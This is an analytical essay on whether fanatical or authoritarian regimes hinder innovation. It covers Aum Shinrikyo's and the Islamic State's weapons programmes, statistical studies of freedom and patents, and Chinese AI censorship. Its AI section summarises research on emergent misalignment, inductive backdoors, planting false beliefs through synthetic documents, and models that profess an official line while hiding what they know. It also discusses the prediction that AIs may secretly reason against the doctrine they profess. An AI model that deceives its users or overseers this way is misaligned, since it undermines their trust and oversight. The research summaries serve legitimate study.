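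By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid the sect. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that Asahara learned of this on 18 March and ordered his followers to make sarin for an attack on Tokyo, probably to forestall the raid. On 20 March his followers released the sarin on rush-hour underground trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A 14th victim died in 2020. Bleek writes that the sect's attempts to assassinate individuals with chemicals all failed, but Japanese courts found that one such attempt killed a man in Osaka in December 1994.

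This was a poor return by the sect's own standards. The bombs on Madrid's commuter trains in 2004 killed more than 190 people at a tiny fraction of the cost. But Yuki and colleagues judge that the sect's chemical programme was more capable than the death toll from the Tokyo subway attack suggests. An accident had closed its main chemical plant the summer before the attack, and the sect had destroyed its stocks at the start of 1995 after a newspaper reported suspicious traces near one of its sites.

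### Obedience, secrecy and persistence

Asahara ranked his followers by their spiritual progress, as he judged it, and gave authority to those he considered most devoted, so an astrophysicist came to supervise chemists and biologists. His followers' devotion also let him start and fund projects at once, without having to persuade a committee or a sceptical investor. Yuki and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy helped the programmes begin but distorted their development and the group's assessment of them.

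Contradicting Asahara was dangerous. In early 1989 members killed a man who wanted to leave. He had become disillusioned after his best friend died during a ritual and the leaders secretly burned the body. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out most of the later crimes, which made it hard for any of them to quit. In these conditions one would expect false reporting like that which misled China's leaders in the Great Leap Forward. Aum released a product that had failed its test on mice, which is consistent with false reporting but doesn't show whether Endo's team hid the result or Asahara ignored it. Asahara also tended to blame outsiders when things went wrong, according to Fair Observer, which gave his followers less reason to look for faults in their own work.

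Secrecy did at least as much harm. Aum avoided ordering biological material from legitimate suppliers because the police might have traced it, and it could not ask independent specialists what it was doing wrong. In 1994 it tried and failed to recruit chemical weapons engineers from Russia. When the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, Aum assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its laboratories, although the police knew nothing about them. Any illegal group would face these problems, whatever it believed.

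The sect's refusal to give up counted in its favor. If each attempt at a weapon had, hypothetically, a 10% chance of success, a group that stopped after two failures would have had a 19% chance of ever succeeding, while one that made ten attempts would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This holds only if the attempts are independent, and Aum's biological attempts were not, because the group kept repeating the same basic mistakes. Its chemists did better, and the group carried out fatal attacks after several failed ones. Al-Qaeda, which was no less fanatical, also looked into chemical and biological weapons, but got little from them and relied on bombs and hijacked aircraft. A group can evidently be certain of its cause and still give up on a weapon that doesn't work.

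Aum was also very lucky. Japan had registered it as a religious corporation, and officials were reluctant to investigate a religion. The police took samples after the neighbours complained in 1993 but did not have them tested until after the Tokyo attack.

### The Islamic State's factories

The Islamic State took Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014 and held it for three years. It no longer had to hide its workshops there, and it could tax the population, seize machinery and raw materials, and employ residents whether or not they shared its beliefs. One of them, Suleiman al-Afari, a geologist in the Iraqi civil service, told *The Washington Post* in 2019 that he had helped make chemical weapons because the militants had become the government and he worked for them.

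The Islamic State's Committee of Military Development and Manufacturing oversaw its arms production. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that the committee had a monthly budget of more than a million dollars, plus money for raw materials, and that payroll records listed over 1,000 fighters in production. If that budget held for three years, it totaled at least 36 million dollars, roughly the same order of magnitude as Aum's spending.

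The Islamic State got far more for its money. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, sent investigators to six factories near Mosul during the Iraqi army's assault on the city in late 2016. They found that the group had produced tens of thousands of munitions. One of the organisation's experts, James Bevan, told von Hein in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented* that most were mortar bombs, along with at least two types of rocket. A central authority set standards and checked quality, according to HSToday, and workers painted and labelled the munitions much as a national army would. One workshop occupied a church hall (Stars and Stripes, *A look at how Islamic State turned church hall into weapons plant*). The investigators called the arrangement a "complex, centrally controlled industrial production system". Production continued even after the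 assault had begun, as Bangor Daily News' *ISIS becoming more sophisticated in weapons production, report finds* (2016) mentions mortar rounds dated October 2016.

The Islamic State copied these weapons from munitions that armies had used for generations, and it had captured enough of the originals to study. Its achievement was in organisation, where Aum was weakest.

Doctrine hardly interfered with this work. In 2014 the Islamic State banned subjects such as philosophy, archaeology and political science at Mosul's university but kept the laboratories for weapons research. An internal document on how to run the state called for local factories so that arms dealers could not pressure it. The regime in effect shielded its weapons committee from the creed it brutally enforced on everyone else.

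#### Drones

The Islamic State's most inventive weapons were small consumer camera drones that it bought and adapted to attack soldiers. In October 2016 one of them killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, recalled a day early in the battle for Mosul when the group flew 70 drones and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

The Islamic State had found a use for cheap drones that richer armies had neglected, so for some months it was close to the frontier in this narrow field. It did not have to invent the flight controls, cameras or batteries, because commercial companies had already spent heavily on them. The attacks declined during 2017 as the coalition brought in jamming equipment and attacked the workshops, and the largest drone maker restricted flights over the area. Both sides in the war in Ukraine later used the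 same method on a far larger scale.

#### The chemical programme

The Islamic State assigned hundreds of people to chemical weapons work and advertised for scientists, attracting recruits from countries including France, Belgium and the United States. Its researchers tested poisons on prisoners. *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a factsheet by UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes, reports that the group developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two into working weapons. UN News reports that it turned three into weapons.

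In the best-documented attack, on the town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016, the group used mustard gas, a weapon of the First World War. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment. The UN team identified at least 12 other attacks in Iraq. The analysis firm IHS counted at least 52, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017), but its count includes Syria and probably accepts weaker evidence. The UN team had identified more than 3,000 victims by late 2021, according to Yönt's *UN Investigative Team Presents Report on ISIL Activities in Iraq*. Many have lasting illnesses, so the low number of deaths understates the suffering. However, the programme achieved very little militarily. The Islamic State killed thousands with guns and bombs, and its chemical weapons are not known to have decided any battle.

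The programme also depended on Mosul. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* notes that chemical attacks outside the city stopped once Iraqi forces had cut it off in 2017. This suggests that the group had no other production site, although American intelligence believed that it was setting up a new team in Syria. An American-led airstrike had already killed one of the programme's main specialists, a veteran of Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme, in January 2015.

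### Copying and inventing

Both groups did better adapting technology that already worked than doing their own research. The Islamic State succeeded with mortar bombs and hobby drones. Aum killed people with a nerve agent that German chemists had discovered in the 1930s, but it failed with biology, where it lacked practical skill, and with its futuristic machines. Copying was not always easy, though. Aum bought Russian rifles and the equipment to manufacture its own version, planning to make about 1,000, and had finished one by early 1995.

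It is hard to blame fanaticism for Aum's disorder, since the Islamic State was just as fanatical and ran its factories well. Aum's troubles came more from a leader who interfered in technical choices and from the need to hide. The Islamic State's commanders needed ammunition every week and would soon have noticed if it didn't work, whereas Aum could go for years without a real test. Fanaticism did more damage to both groups by making them powerful enemies. The police raided Aum two days after the Tokyo attack, and a coalition of dozens of countries helped destroy the Islamic State's rule, so neither group had time to improve its weapons further.

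These two cases are also unusual, since few violent groups have attempted anything so ambitious. Those that tried and gave up left little for historians to study. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how the sect became the best-known example of chemical and biological terrorism for security services around the world.

AI could supply some of the expertise that such groups have lacked. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of this kind. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that leading models gave better advice on laboratory problems than specialists with doctorates. But advice may not replace practical skill. In a trial published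 by the research organisation Active Site in early 2026, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, and those who could consult AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks than those who had only the internet. Models have improved greatly since then, and some are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards. A secretive group could consult such a model without alerting anyone, which Aum could not do with human experts. Its advice would help, though, only if the members were free to act on it when it contradicted their leader.

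## What cross-country statistics show about regimes and innovation

Economists and political scientists have compared many countries over many years to see what usually happens. Famous cases are a poor guide to this, because historians tend to choose regimes that achieved or ruined something remarkable. The researchers agree that freer countries patent more, but disagree about whether freedom is the reason. Their data are much better on democracy, academic freedom and religious belief than on fanaticism.

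### Measuring innovation and doctrine

Most studies count patent applications. A simple count gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a major invention, so researchers often also count how many later patents cite each patent. Neither measure captures secret weapons research, where ideological states have done some of their best work. Another measure is total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It includes improvements that nobody patented, but economists calculate it from official output figures, which dictatorships tend to exaggerate.

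Cross-country studies usually take their data on political conditions from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate countries for each year since 1900 or earlier. Its Academic Freedom Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines five ratings, including freedom to research and teach and the independence of universities. A country scores 0 out of 4 for freedom to research and teach if scholars in every discipline consistently face interference, and 1 if scholars in only some disciplines do.

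Official doctrine is harder to measure. In *Claiming the right to rule*, Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues had experts rate how far governments in 183 countries between 1900 and 2019 justified their rule by ideology, performance, the person of the leader or legal procedures. These ratings record what rulers claim, so a cynical government and a fanatical one could get the same score for ideology.

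### The standard regression

Comparing the average democracy with the average autocracy is misleading because democracies tend to be richer. In a hypothetical set of eight countries, only income affects patenting, and rich countries file 400 patents per million people while poor ones file 40. Three of the four democracies are rich, but only one of the four autocracies is. The democracies then average 310 patents per million and the autocracies 130, although the form of government has no effect.

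Researchers therefore look at how each country changes over time. A typical regression is

ln P(i, t+2) = β × F(i, t) + c(i) + y(t) + e(i, t)

- P(i, t+2) is the number of patent applications in country i two years after year t. Taking the logarithm (ln) makes the equation describe percentage changes.
- F(i, t) is the country's freedom score in year t.
- c(i) is a constant for each country. It absorbs whatever stays the same there, such as geography or a long-standing advantage in wealth.
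- y(t) is a constant for each year, which absorbs changes that affect every country, such as a worldwide boom.
- e(i, t) is everything else.
- β is the effect the researchers want to know. Raising freedom by one unit multiplies patents by e^β, where e is about 2.718.

For example, an autocracy's patents might rise from 100 to 200 a year while a second country becomes a democracy and its patents rise from 1,000 to 2,200. If the second country's patents had also doubled, they would have reached 2,000, so the method attributes the extra 10% to democracy. The second country's large initial lead does not affect the result.

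The method gives the right answer only if the second country would have doubled its patents without democracy, and this is often doubtful. For example, countries tend to become democracies after an economic slump, so some of the later gains may be a recovery that would have happened anyway. *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, adjusts for these earlier changes in output and estimates that democratisation raises income per head by about 20% in the long run. But that result is about growth, which can come from investment or schooling as well as invention.

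The country constants also remove some of the evidence. North Korea has had hardly any academic freedom since its foundation, so c(i) absorbs its poor record, which then adds almost nothing to the estimated effect of academic freedom. A regression with a two-year lag would also miss most of the slow damage that the Nazi dismissals did to German university departments, which were still behind in 1980.

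### Democracy and patents

*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) tested Popper's claim that open societies are better at science, using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. Democracies innovated more than autocracies, but becoming a democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their originality or how often they were cited.

This is evidence against a quick benefit from elections, but many of the new democracies in this period were former communist states whose research budgets collapsed along with the old economy. Russian scientists became much freer after 1991 but also much poorer, so it is hard to separate the effects of freedom and poverty by comparing their work before and after.

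Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, retested the claim on 132 countries between 1980 and 2017, using past values of the data to address the possibility that innovation affects politics. They found that democracy had a positive effect on innovation. However, one of their two measures was trademark applications, which are weak evidence of new technology because a trademark may protect only a new brand name.

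The disagreement may arise because elections matter less than the free flow of information. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) uses data from 121 countries to compare two ways democracy might help innovation: by encouraging market-friendly laws, and by letting people find and exchange information. Democracy's effect came mainly through information. Market-friendly laws and free information do not always go together. Singapore, for example, has very market-friendly laws but also censorship. The study has only about ten years of data per country, which is too little to rule out a third factor, such as a growing middle class, that encouraged both free information and invention.

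Knutsen (2015), in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run*, explains why a dictator might restrict information even when this slows technological change and leaves him less to spend on himself. Free communication helps opponents organise, so restricting it improves his chance of staying in power. Knutsen concludes from a global dataset that democracy speeds up technological change. A dictator can reason this way without holding any creed, so the finding supports the part of the old argument that applies to any authoritarian regime, but it doesn't show that dogma adds to the harm.

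### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of scientists' own freedom. It covers 157 countries from 1900 to 2015 and uses the regression set out above. A one-standard-deviation increase in academic freedom, roughly a third of the index's scale, is associated with 41% more patent applications two years later. It is also associated with 29% more citations five years later, even among countries with the same number of patents.

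The effect on patent applications depends heavily on which countries the researchers include. The percentages below come from their coefficients.

| Sample | Change in patent applications for one standard deviation more academic freedom |
|---|---|
| All 157 countries | +41% |
| All countries with data on income, population and migration, allowing for these | +32% |
| All countries, after 1980 only | +36% |
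| The 25 countries with the most patents | +115% |
| The 75 countries with the most patents | +49% |
| The other 82 countries | −6% |

Academic freedom thus seems to matter most in countries that already do a lot of research, as one would expect if free inquiry helps people discover new things more than it helps them adopt existing ones. But the researchers chose the top 25 countries by total patents over the whole period, which favours countries whose patenting grew a lot, so the 115% figure may be too high.

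The study also counts patent applications filed in a country by foreign companies protecting their products there, so a country that opens up to trade may receive more applications without inventing more. It records zero patents wherever the database has none, although some countries hadn't reported theirs. The result after 1980, when the records are better, suggests that missing reports don't explain the whole effect.

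The freedom scores may be biased by hindsight. In the past few years, experts rated conditions as far back as 1900, and those who knew that a country's science had flourished may have rated its universities as freer than they were.

Inventive countries may also become freer, instead of the reverse. To address this, Audretsch and colleagues used instrumental variables. They predicted each country's academic freedom from something else, such as how democratic it had been five years earlier, and found that higher predicted freedom went with 37% to 61% more patents. The method works only if earlier democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom. Audretsch and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' null result in support of this assumption, but the two findings are hard to reconcile. If democracy raises academic freedom and academic freedom raises patenting, then countries that become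 democracies should patent more, and Gao and colleagues did not find this. Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open and suggest looking for natural experiments in countries such as Germany, Korea and the former Soviet Union.

### Rulers who block discoveries

None of these studies measures doctrine. *Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2022) comes closer, using surveys from 1980 to 2010 in which people in many countries said whether they were religious, believed in God and went to services. A country where the share of religious people was 10 percentage points higher had about 37% fewer patents per person. The gap was about 21% after the researchers accounted for differences in income, population, education, patent law, foreign investment and religious freedom. They found a similar pattern among American states, which share a national government and patent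 office.

They rightly claim no causal effect. Their regressions compare religious countries with secular ones without country fixed effects, so other lasting differences between the countries could explain the results. Science may also have weakened religion in the more inventive countries. Also, a devout population is not the same as a dogmatic government. In countries that had ever been communist, religiosity had no significant link with patents, perhaps because the doctrine their governments enforced was not religious.

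The main contribution of the paper is a mathematical model of a ruler who represents a religious majority. Discoveries arrive at random, and each makes the economy more productive. Some of them also contradict the faith and weaken it, which believers experience as a loss. The ruler has to decide in advance whether to pay for censorship. He does so if

cost of censorship ≤ q × [V(strong) − (1 + g) × V(weak)]

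Here q is the chance that a faith-weakening discovery arrives, and g is the productivity gain it would bring. V(strong) and V(weak) are how well off believers would be with their faith intact and weakened, respectively, before counting that gain.

If q is 40%, g is 10%, and the discovery would cut believers' welfare from 100 to 80 before the gain is counted, then allowing it leaves them with 1.1 × 80 = 88. Blocking it leaves them 12 better off, and since the discovery arrives 40% of the time, censorship is worth up to 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. If their welfare would fall only to 95, allowing the discovery gives them 104.5, and the ruler would allow it even if censorship cost nothing. A ruler can therefore rationally block a discovery while fully understanding what his country will lose.

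In the model, societies settle into three patterns. Secular societies allow every discovery and gradually lose their faith. Moderately religious ones also allow discoveries, because their churches revise doctrine to fit, as the Catholic Church did in 1822 when it let people teach that the Earth goes round the Sun. Intensely religious ones block discoveries. Censorship becomes more expensive as a society advances, so some of them eventually give it up. Their growth then speeds up, but they never catch up.

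The size of the loss depends on how many discoveries contradict the doctrine. If new ideas would raise a country's productivity by 10% per generation, and a fifth of that gain comes from forbidden ideas, censorship cuts growth to 8%. The handicap is mild even after ten generations, or some 250 years, when the country's productivity is about 17% below that of a country that blocked nothing.

It is mild partly because, in the model, censors block only the offending discoveries and scientists never emigrate. Real censorship spreads more widely, as it did from Soviet genetics into neighbouring fields. Bénabou and colleagues write that the model also applies to ideologies such as communism and Nazism when science undermines their factual claims. But they do not test it directly, which would require a record of what governments blocked and what the blocked ideas would have been worth.

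### Catholic schools in nineteenth-century France

Comparisons within one country avoid many of these problems. *Devotion and Development* (Squicciarini 2019) studies France during the Second Industrial Revolution, from 1870 to 1914, when factories began to need workers with some technical education. About 98% of the population was Catholic, but some districts were much more devout than others. The paper measures devotion by the share of priests who refused in 1791 to swear loyalty to the revolutionary government's new constitution for the Church, a choice that depended largely on their parishioners' attitudes.

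She found that the more devout areas had less industry after 1870 but not before. They were slower to adopt the new technical curriculum and sent more children to Catholic schools, whose lessons were more religious. Moving from a department with few Catholic schools (the 10th percentile) to one with many (the 90th) lowered the share of workers in industry about a decade later by 6.2 percentage points, from an average of 28%. The effect was strongest after 10 to 15 years, when the pupils had started work. The delay suggests that the schools affected industry rather than the reverse.

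Kelly (2021), in *Devotion or Deprivation*, replies that the devout districts were simply poor. The north and east of France had been richer for centuries, with better soil and higher wages, and industry developed there. When he controls for this regional divide, the estimated effect of devotion in 1901 falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. When he also controls for living standards, it is close to zero. The effect also disappears if he measures devotion by the number of clergy or by donations to the Church. In his account, nuns and brothers who worked for very low wages opened schools where there were few public ones, especially for girls, so the alternative to a Catholic school was often no school.

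Most of Kelly's controls date from the 1830s to the 1850s, and Squicciarini finds that devotion made no difference before 1870, so it is hard to argue that the controls hide part of the effect because religion had made those districts poor. Her comparison of the same departments before and after 1870 is a better answer to Kelly because it removes fixed differences in wealth, but he reports that this result also vanishes once he allows for school enrolment in 1863. The French evidence that doctrine held back industry is therefore weak. It also concerns parents' choices in a country whose government was promoting technical education, so it reveals little about what happens when the state supports the doctrine.

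### China

China is the largest exception to the pattern in these studies. Its academic freedom score in 2021 was below 0.25, in the same range as Iran's and Saudi Arabia's, after falling by 0.12 in ten years. Audretsch and colleagues note that a regulation has required every university department to have a party-appointed leader since 2013. Over the same period, China became the world's largest producer of research by most counts.

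- Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy credited China with 27.2% of the most-cited 1% of scientific papers published from 2018 to 2020, compared with 24.9% for the United States.
- According to the World Intellectual Property Organization, applicants from China filed about 1.8 million of the world's 3.7 million patent applications in 2024.
- In 2024 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranked China first in high-impact research in 57 of 64 important technologies. China had led in only three of them in the mid-2000s.

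All three measures probably overstate how innovative China is. Local governments paid people to apply for patents for many years, and many of the applications were for trivial inventions. Applying for protection abroad costs more, so people do it mainly for inventions they think are valuable. Applicants from China filed about 70,000 of the 274,000 applications under the international patent treaty in 2024, still more than those from any other country but only about a quarter of the total.

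Citations have a similar problem, since Chinese scientists cite one another unusually often. *Paper Tiger?* (2024), by Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay, compares how often each country cites its own work with what its size would predict. China had the largest excess of any major country. After correcting for this, China ranked fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The Australian ranking has the same weakness because it also counts well-cited papers. A country can also lead in papers about jet engines without being able to build the best one. China's C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023, flies on engines from a French-American company.

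Export sales are harder to inflate than citation counts. In 2022 the International Energy Agency put China's share of every stage of solar panel manufacturing at more than 80%, and Chinese companies also lead the world in batteries for electric cars. Other countries made the original discoveries in both fields, but no other country can now manufacture the products as cheaply at that scale, which is also a technological frontier. Even if the citation counts are inflated, China has reached the frontier in several large industries at once, which the Soviet Union never did.

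#### Whether China refutes the claim

China's success shows that a state can reach the frontier without free elections or free universities, but restrictions may still slow its research down. Taken literally, Audretsch and colleagues' estimate implies that China would file at least two-thirds more patents if its academics were as free as those in Western Europe, though nobody can check that figure. China has 1.4 billion people, and on the Japanese figures the United States produces nearly four times as many of the most-cited papers per person. Much of that gap reflects wealth, and total output matters more than output per person when states compete.

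Yoon and colleagues mention that authoritarian rule may have an advantage because a government can quickly direct money and researchers to national priorities. This may help most while a country is catching up, because officials can see which technologies have already succeeded elsewhere.

Supporters of the old argument can reply that China's leaders stopped being dogmatic about science after 1978. Under Mao, the same party had persecuted geneticists and wrecked the universities. On this view, China confirms the argument because its science recovered once its rulers gave up fanaticism, even though they kept the dictatorship. The timing fits, but after 1978 China also opened its markets, welcomed foreign companies and sent many students abroad. These changes alone could have produced much of the recovery.

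The reply also risks making the claim impossible to refute, if people call every successful dictatorship pragmatic and every failed one fanatical. A fair test has to classify regimes by how they treat evidence and opponents, before anyone looks at their technology. China counts as pragmatic on most such grounds, because its government lets engineers and natural scientists argue about technical questions and has often changed economic policies that failed. But the government has tightened ideological control of universities since 2012, and so far research output has kept rising. Either the control hardly affects technical work, or the damage is slow to appear.

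### Too few fanatical regimes

The statistics are least informative about clearly fanatical regimes, which are the most relevant to the claim. The three countries whose governments Althaus and Harris classify this way together produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. If leadership in the 64 technologies were proportional to economic output, they would together lead in about a third of one technology (64 × 0.005 ≈ 0.3). They lead in none, which is the likely result even if fanaticism does not harm research.

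Data on such countries are also poor. North Koreans cannot honestly answer a survey about their beliefs, and foreign experts have to rate the country's universities from a distance. Earlier fanatical regimes often didn't last long enough to measure. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and was at war for nearly six of them. The Academic Freedom Index has no German figures for 1945 to 1948.

Most of these studies also measure something other than technological leadership. In a typical year, the typical country in Audretsch and colleagues' data had only about six patent applications, so an average over all countries mostly reflects countries far from the frontier. Only a handful of states have ever led in a major technology, and they differ in size, wealth and history as well as in how they are governed.

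## Building frontier AI under an official doctrine

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, comes almost entirely from the United States and China. China's AI industry is therefore the best available test of how an official doctrine affects this research, though it does not test the effects of fanaticism.

### Researchers, money and ideas

A developer of frontier AI needs researchers, advanced chips, electricity, money, training data and access to other people's ideas. Doctrine has no obvious effect on electricity supply, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

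China now trains most of its own AI researchers. In a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 people who had written papers for DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed investors that January. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China. China still loses many of its best people. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025. But China can withstand such losses because it can staff a company like DeepSeek mainly from its own universities.

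The government also discourages AI staff from travelling. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets there. According to The Information, DeepSeek kept some employees' passports. Such limits harmed Soviet specialists, but they probably do less harm in AI, because researchers post their papers, and often their models, online. Chinese companies publish more about their methods than the leading American ones, which keep theirs secret for commercial reasons.

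Money for AI is scarcer in China. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. The previous edition gave $109 billion for the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion for China, though these figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. Fear of the government may deter some investors. In 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. Any authoritarian government could have done this, with or without an official doctrine.

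### "Core socialist values"

Doctrine most directly affects what models learn and what they may output. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers these services to the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. They also call for accurate output and for true, objective and diverse training data. On some subjects, a company can't meet both the political requirements and those for accuracy and objectivity.

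The rules exempt companies and institutes that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so research laboratories and officials can legally use uncensored models. The government also softened the rules before adopting them. According to The Decoder, an earlier draft required a state safety review of every model and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version requires security assessments only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

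The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out how to test a model. Testers check a sample of the model's answers for 31 kinds of risk, including forbidden political content, discrimination and inaccuracy. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31. The test requires at least 2,000 questions, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions.

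Under the standard, a model must answer every question except those that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, so a model that refuses every political question should fail. The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document that required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of acceptable ones, some of which were about China's political system and history.

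The rule on training data could do more damage. If more than 5% of a sample from one source is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. A foreign news site with 6% forbidden articles would therefore be excluded entirely, including the 94% that are allowed. Strict enforcement could remove much good writing on politics, economics and history from the training data, but hardly any mathematics or computer code.

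Enforcement is probably not that strict. The standard is formally a recommendation, though officials use it when they register services. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates such documents, finds it unclear how closely companies will follow the standard while rushing to release new models. But the political concern behind the rules is unlikely to fade. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's ideological security, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

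### What censorship costs a model

Chinese models censor their answers. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

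Refusal rates alone can mislead, because some models refuse many requests on any topic. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) therefore compares political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, using 58 matched pairs. If Chinese models refused 60% of the political requests and 40% of the others, while American models refused 35% and 30%, the gap would be 20 points for the Chinese models and 5 for the American ones. The 15-point difference would be the extra political refusal specific to the Chinese models. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) instead disguises the political content of a prompt and tests whether the model becomes more likely to answer.

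Censorship matters for technological competition only if it damages abilities unrelated to politics, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. The new version did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning, so the censorship had apparently not weakened those abilities.

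Later that year, the security company CrowdStrike found a side effect. When its researchers asked R1 for ordinary code, 19% of the results had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27% when they added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Presumably nobody at DeepSeek intended this. The finding covers only one model, and a programmer can avoid the problem by leaving out the sensitive word.

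Experiments on other models suggest how such side effects might arise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), several of the same researchers trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. These results suggest that a regime can't be sure a falsehood taught on one subject will affect only the model's answers on that subject, though neither experiment involved a state doctrine or showed a loss of scientific ability.

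Chinese censorship mostly concerns the party, its leaders and some episodes of modern history, subjects an engineer can ignore. If a regime made its models deny evolution or quantum mechanics, it would probably weaken them far more.

### Conforming or pretending to conform

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes two predictions about fanatical regimes. First, fanatics who insist that their AIs share their worldview may lose to rivals whose AIs are built to seek the truth. Second, the AIs may compartmentalise as the fanatics do, professing the doctrine to users while secretly reasoning from evidence. If the second prediction is right, insisting on the doctrine may put these regimes at only a small disadvantage.

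Censored Chinese models already show a simple version of this split. Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen models often gave false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre but occasionally answered the same questions correctly, so the information was still in the model. Unusual prompts, or training in honesty on other subjects, brought out more of it. Developers had trained the models to give the false answers, so these aren't evidence of a secret strategy, but the findings do show that a model can repeat the official line without losing the facts.

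Other training methods change more than a model's answers. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on large numbers of artificial documents that treated a false claim as fact. The models then used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged, much as they would a true one. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were less stable. A regime that only corrects its models' answers may therefore leave their knowledge intact, but filling the training data with doctrine could produce models that reason from it.

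An AI trained to give approved answers could also mislead the rulers, just as a frightened official could. The rulers could keep an uncensored model for their own use, but they would then have to trust the staff who read its answers.

### Surveillance contracts and innovation

Political control can also create business for an AI industry. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. They found that police bought more facial recognition after local unrest, and that places that already had more of it saw less unrest when the weather favoured protest.

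To measure the effect on innovation, Beraja and colleagues studied police contracts in areas where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They compared each company's output before and after its first such contract, allowing for changes that affected all companies. Two years later, companies had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. The increase included commercial software, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

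Unrest may be more common in places where business is booming, which would make the contracts look more useful than they were. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest that could be predicted from the weather, and the results were similar. Police contracts also led to more new software than other government contracts in the same places, probably in part because police work gives a company access to government data to train its software on.

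The study is good evidence against the view that autocrats always discourage innovation, but it counts new products, most of which are minor inventions. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that Chinese AI depends mainly on repression, and camera footage is of little use for teaching a model to write code. The effect also doesn't require a doctrine, because any government that fears protest might buy the software. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, find that AI systems used by democracies also have features that enable authoritarian practices.

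### The gap at the end of 2026

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as an American one from December 2025.

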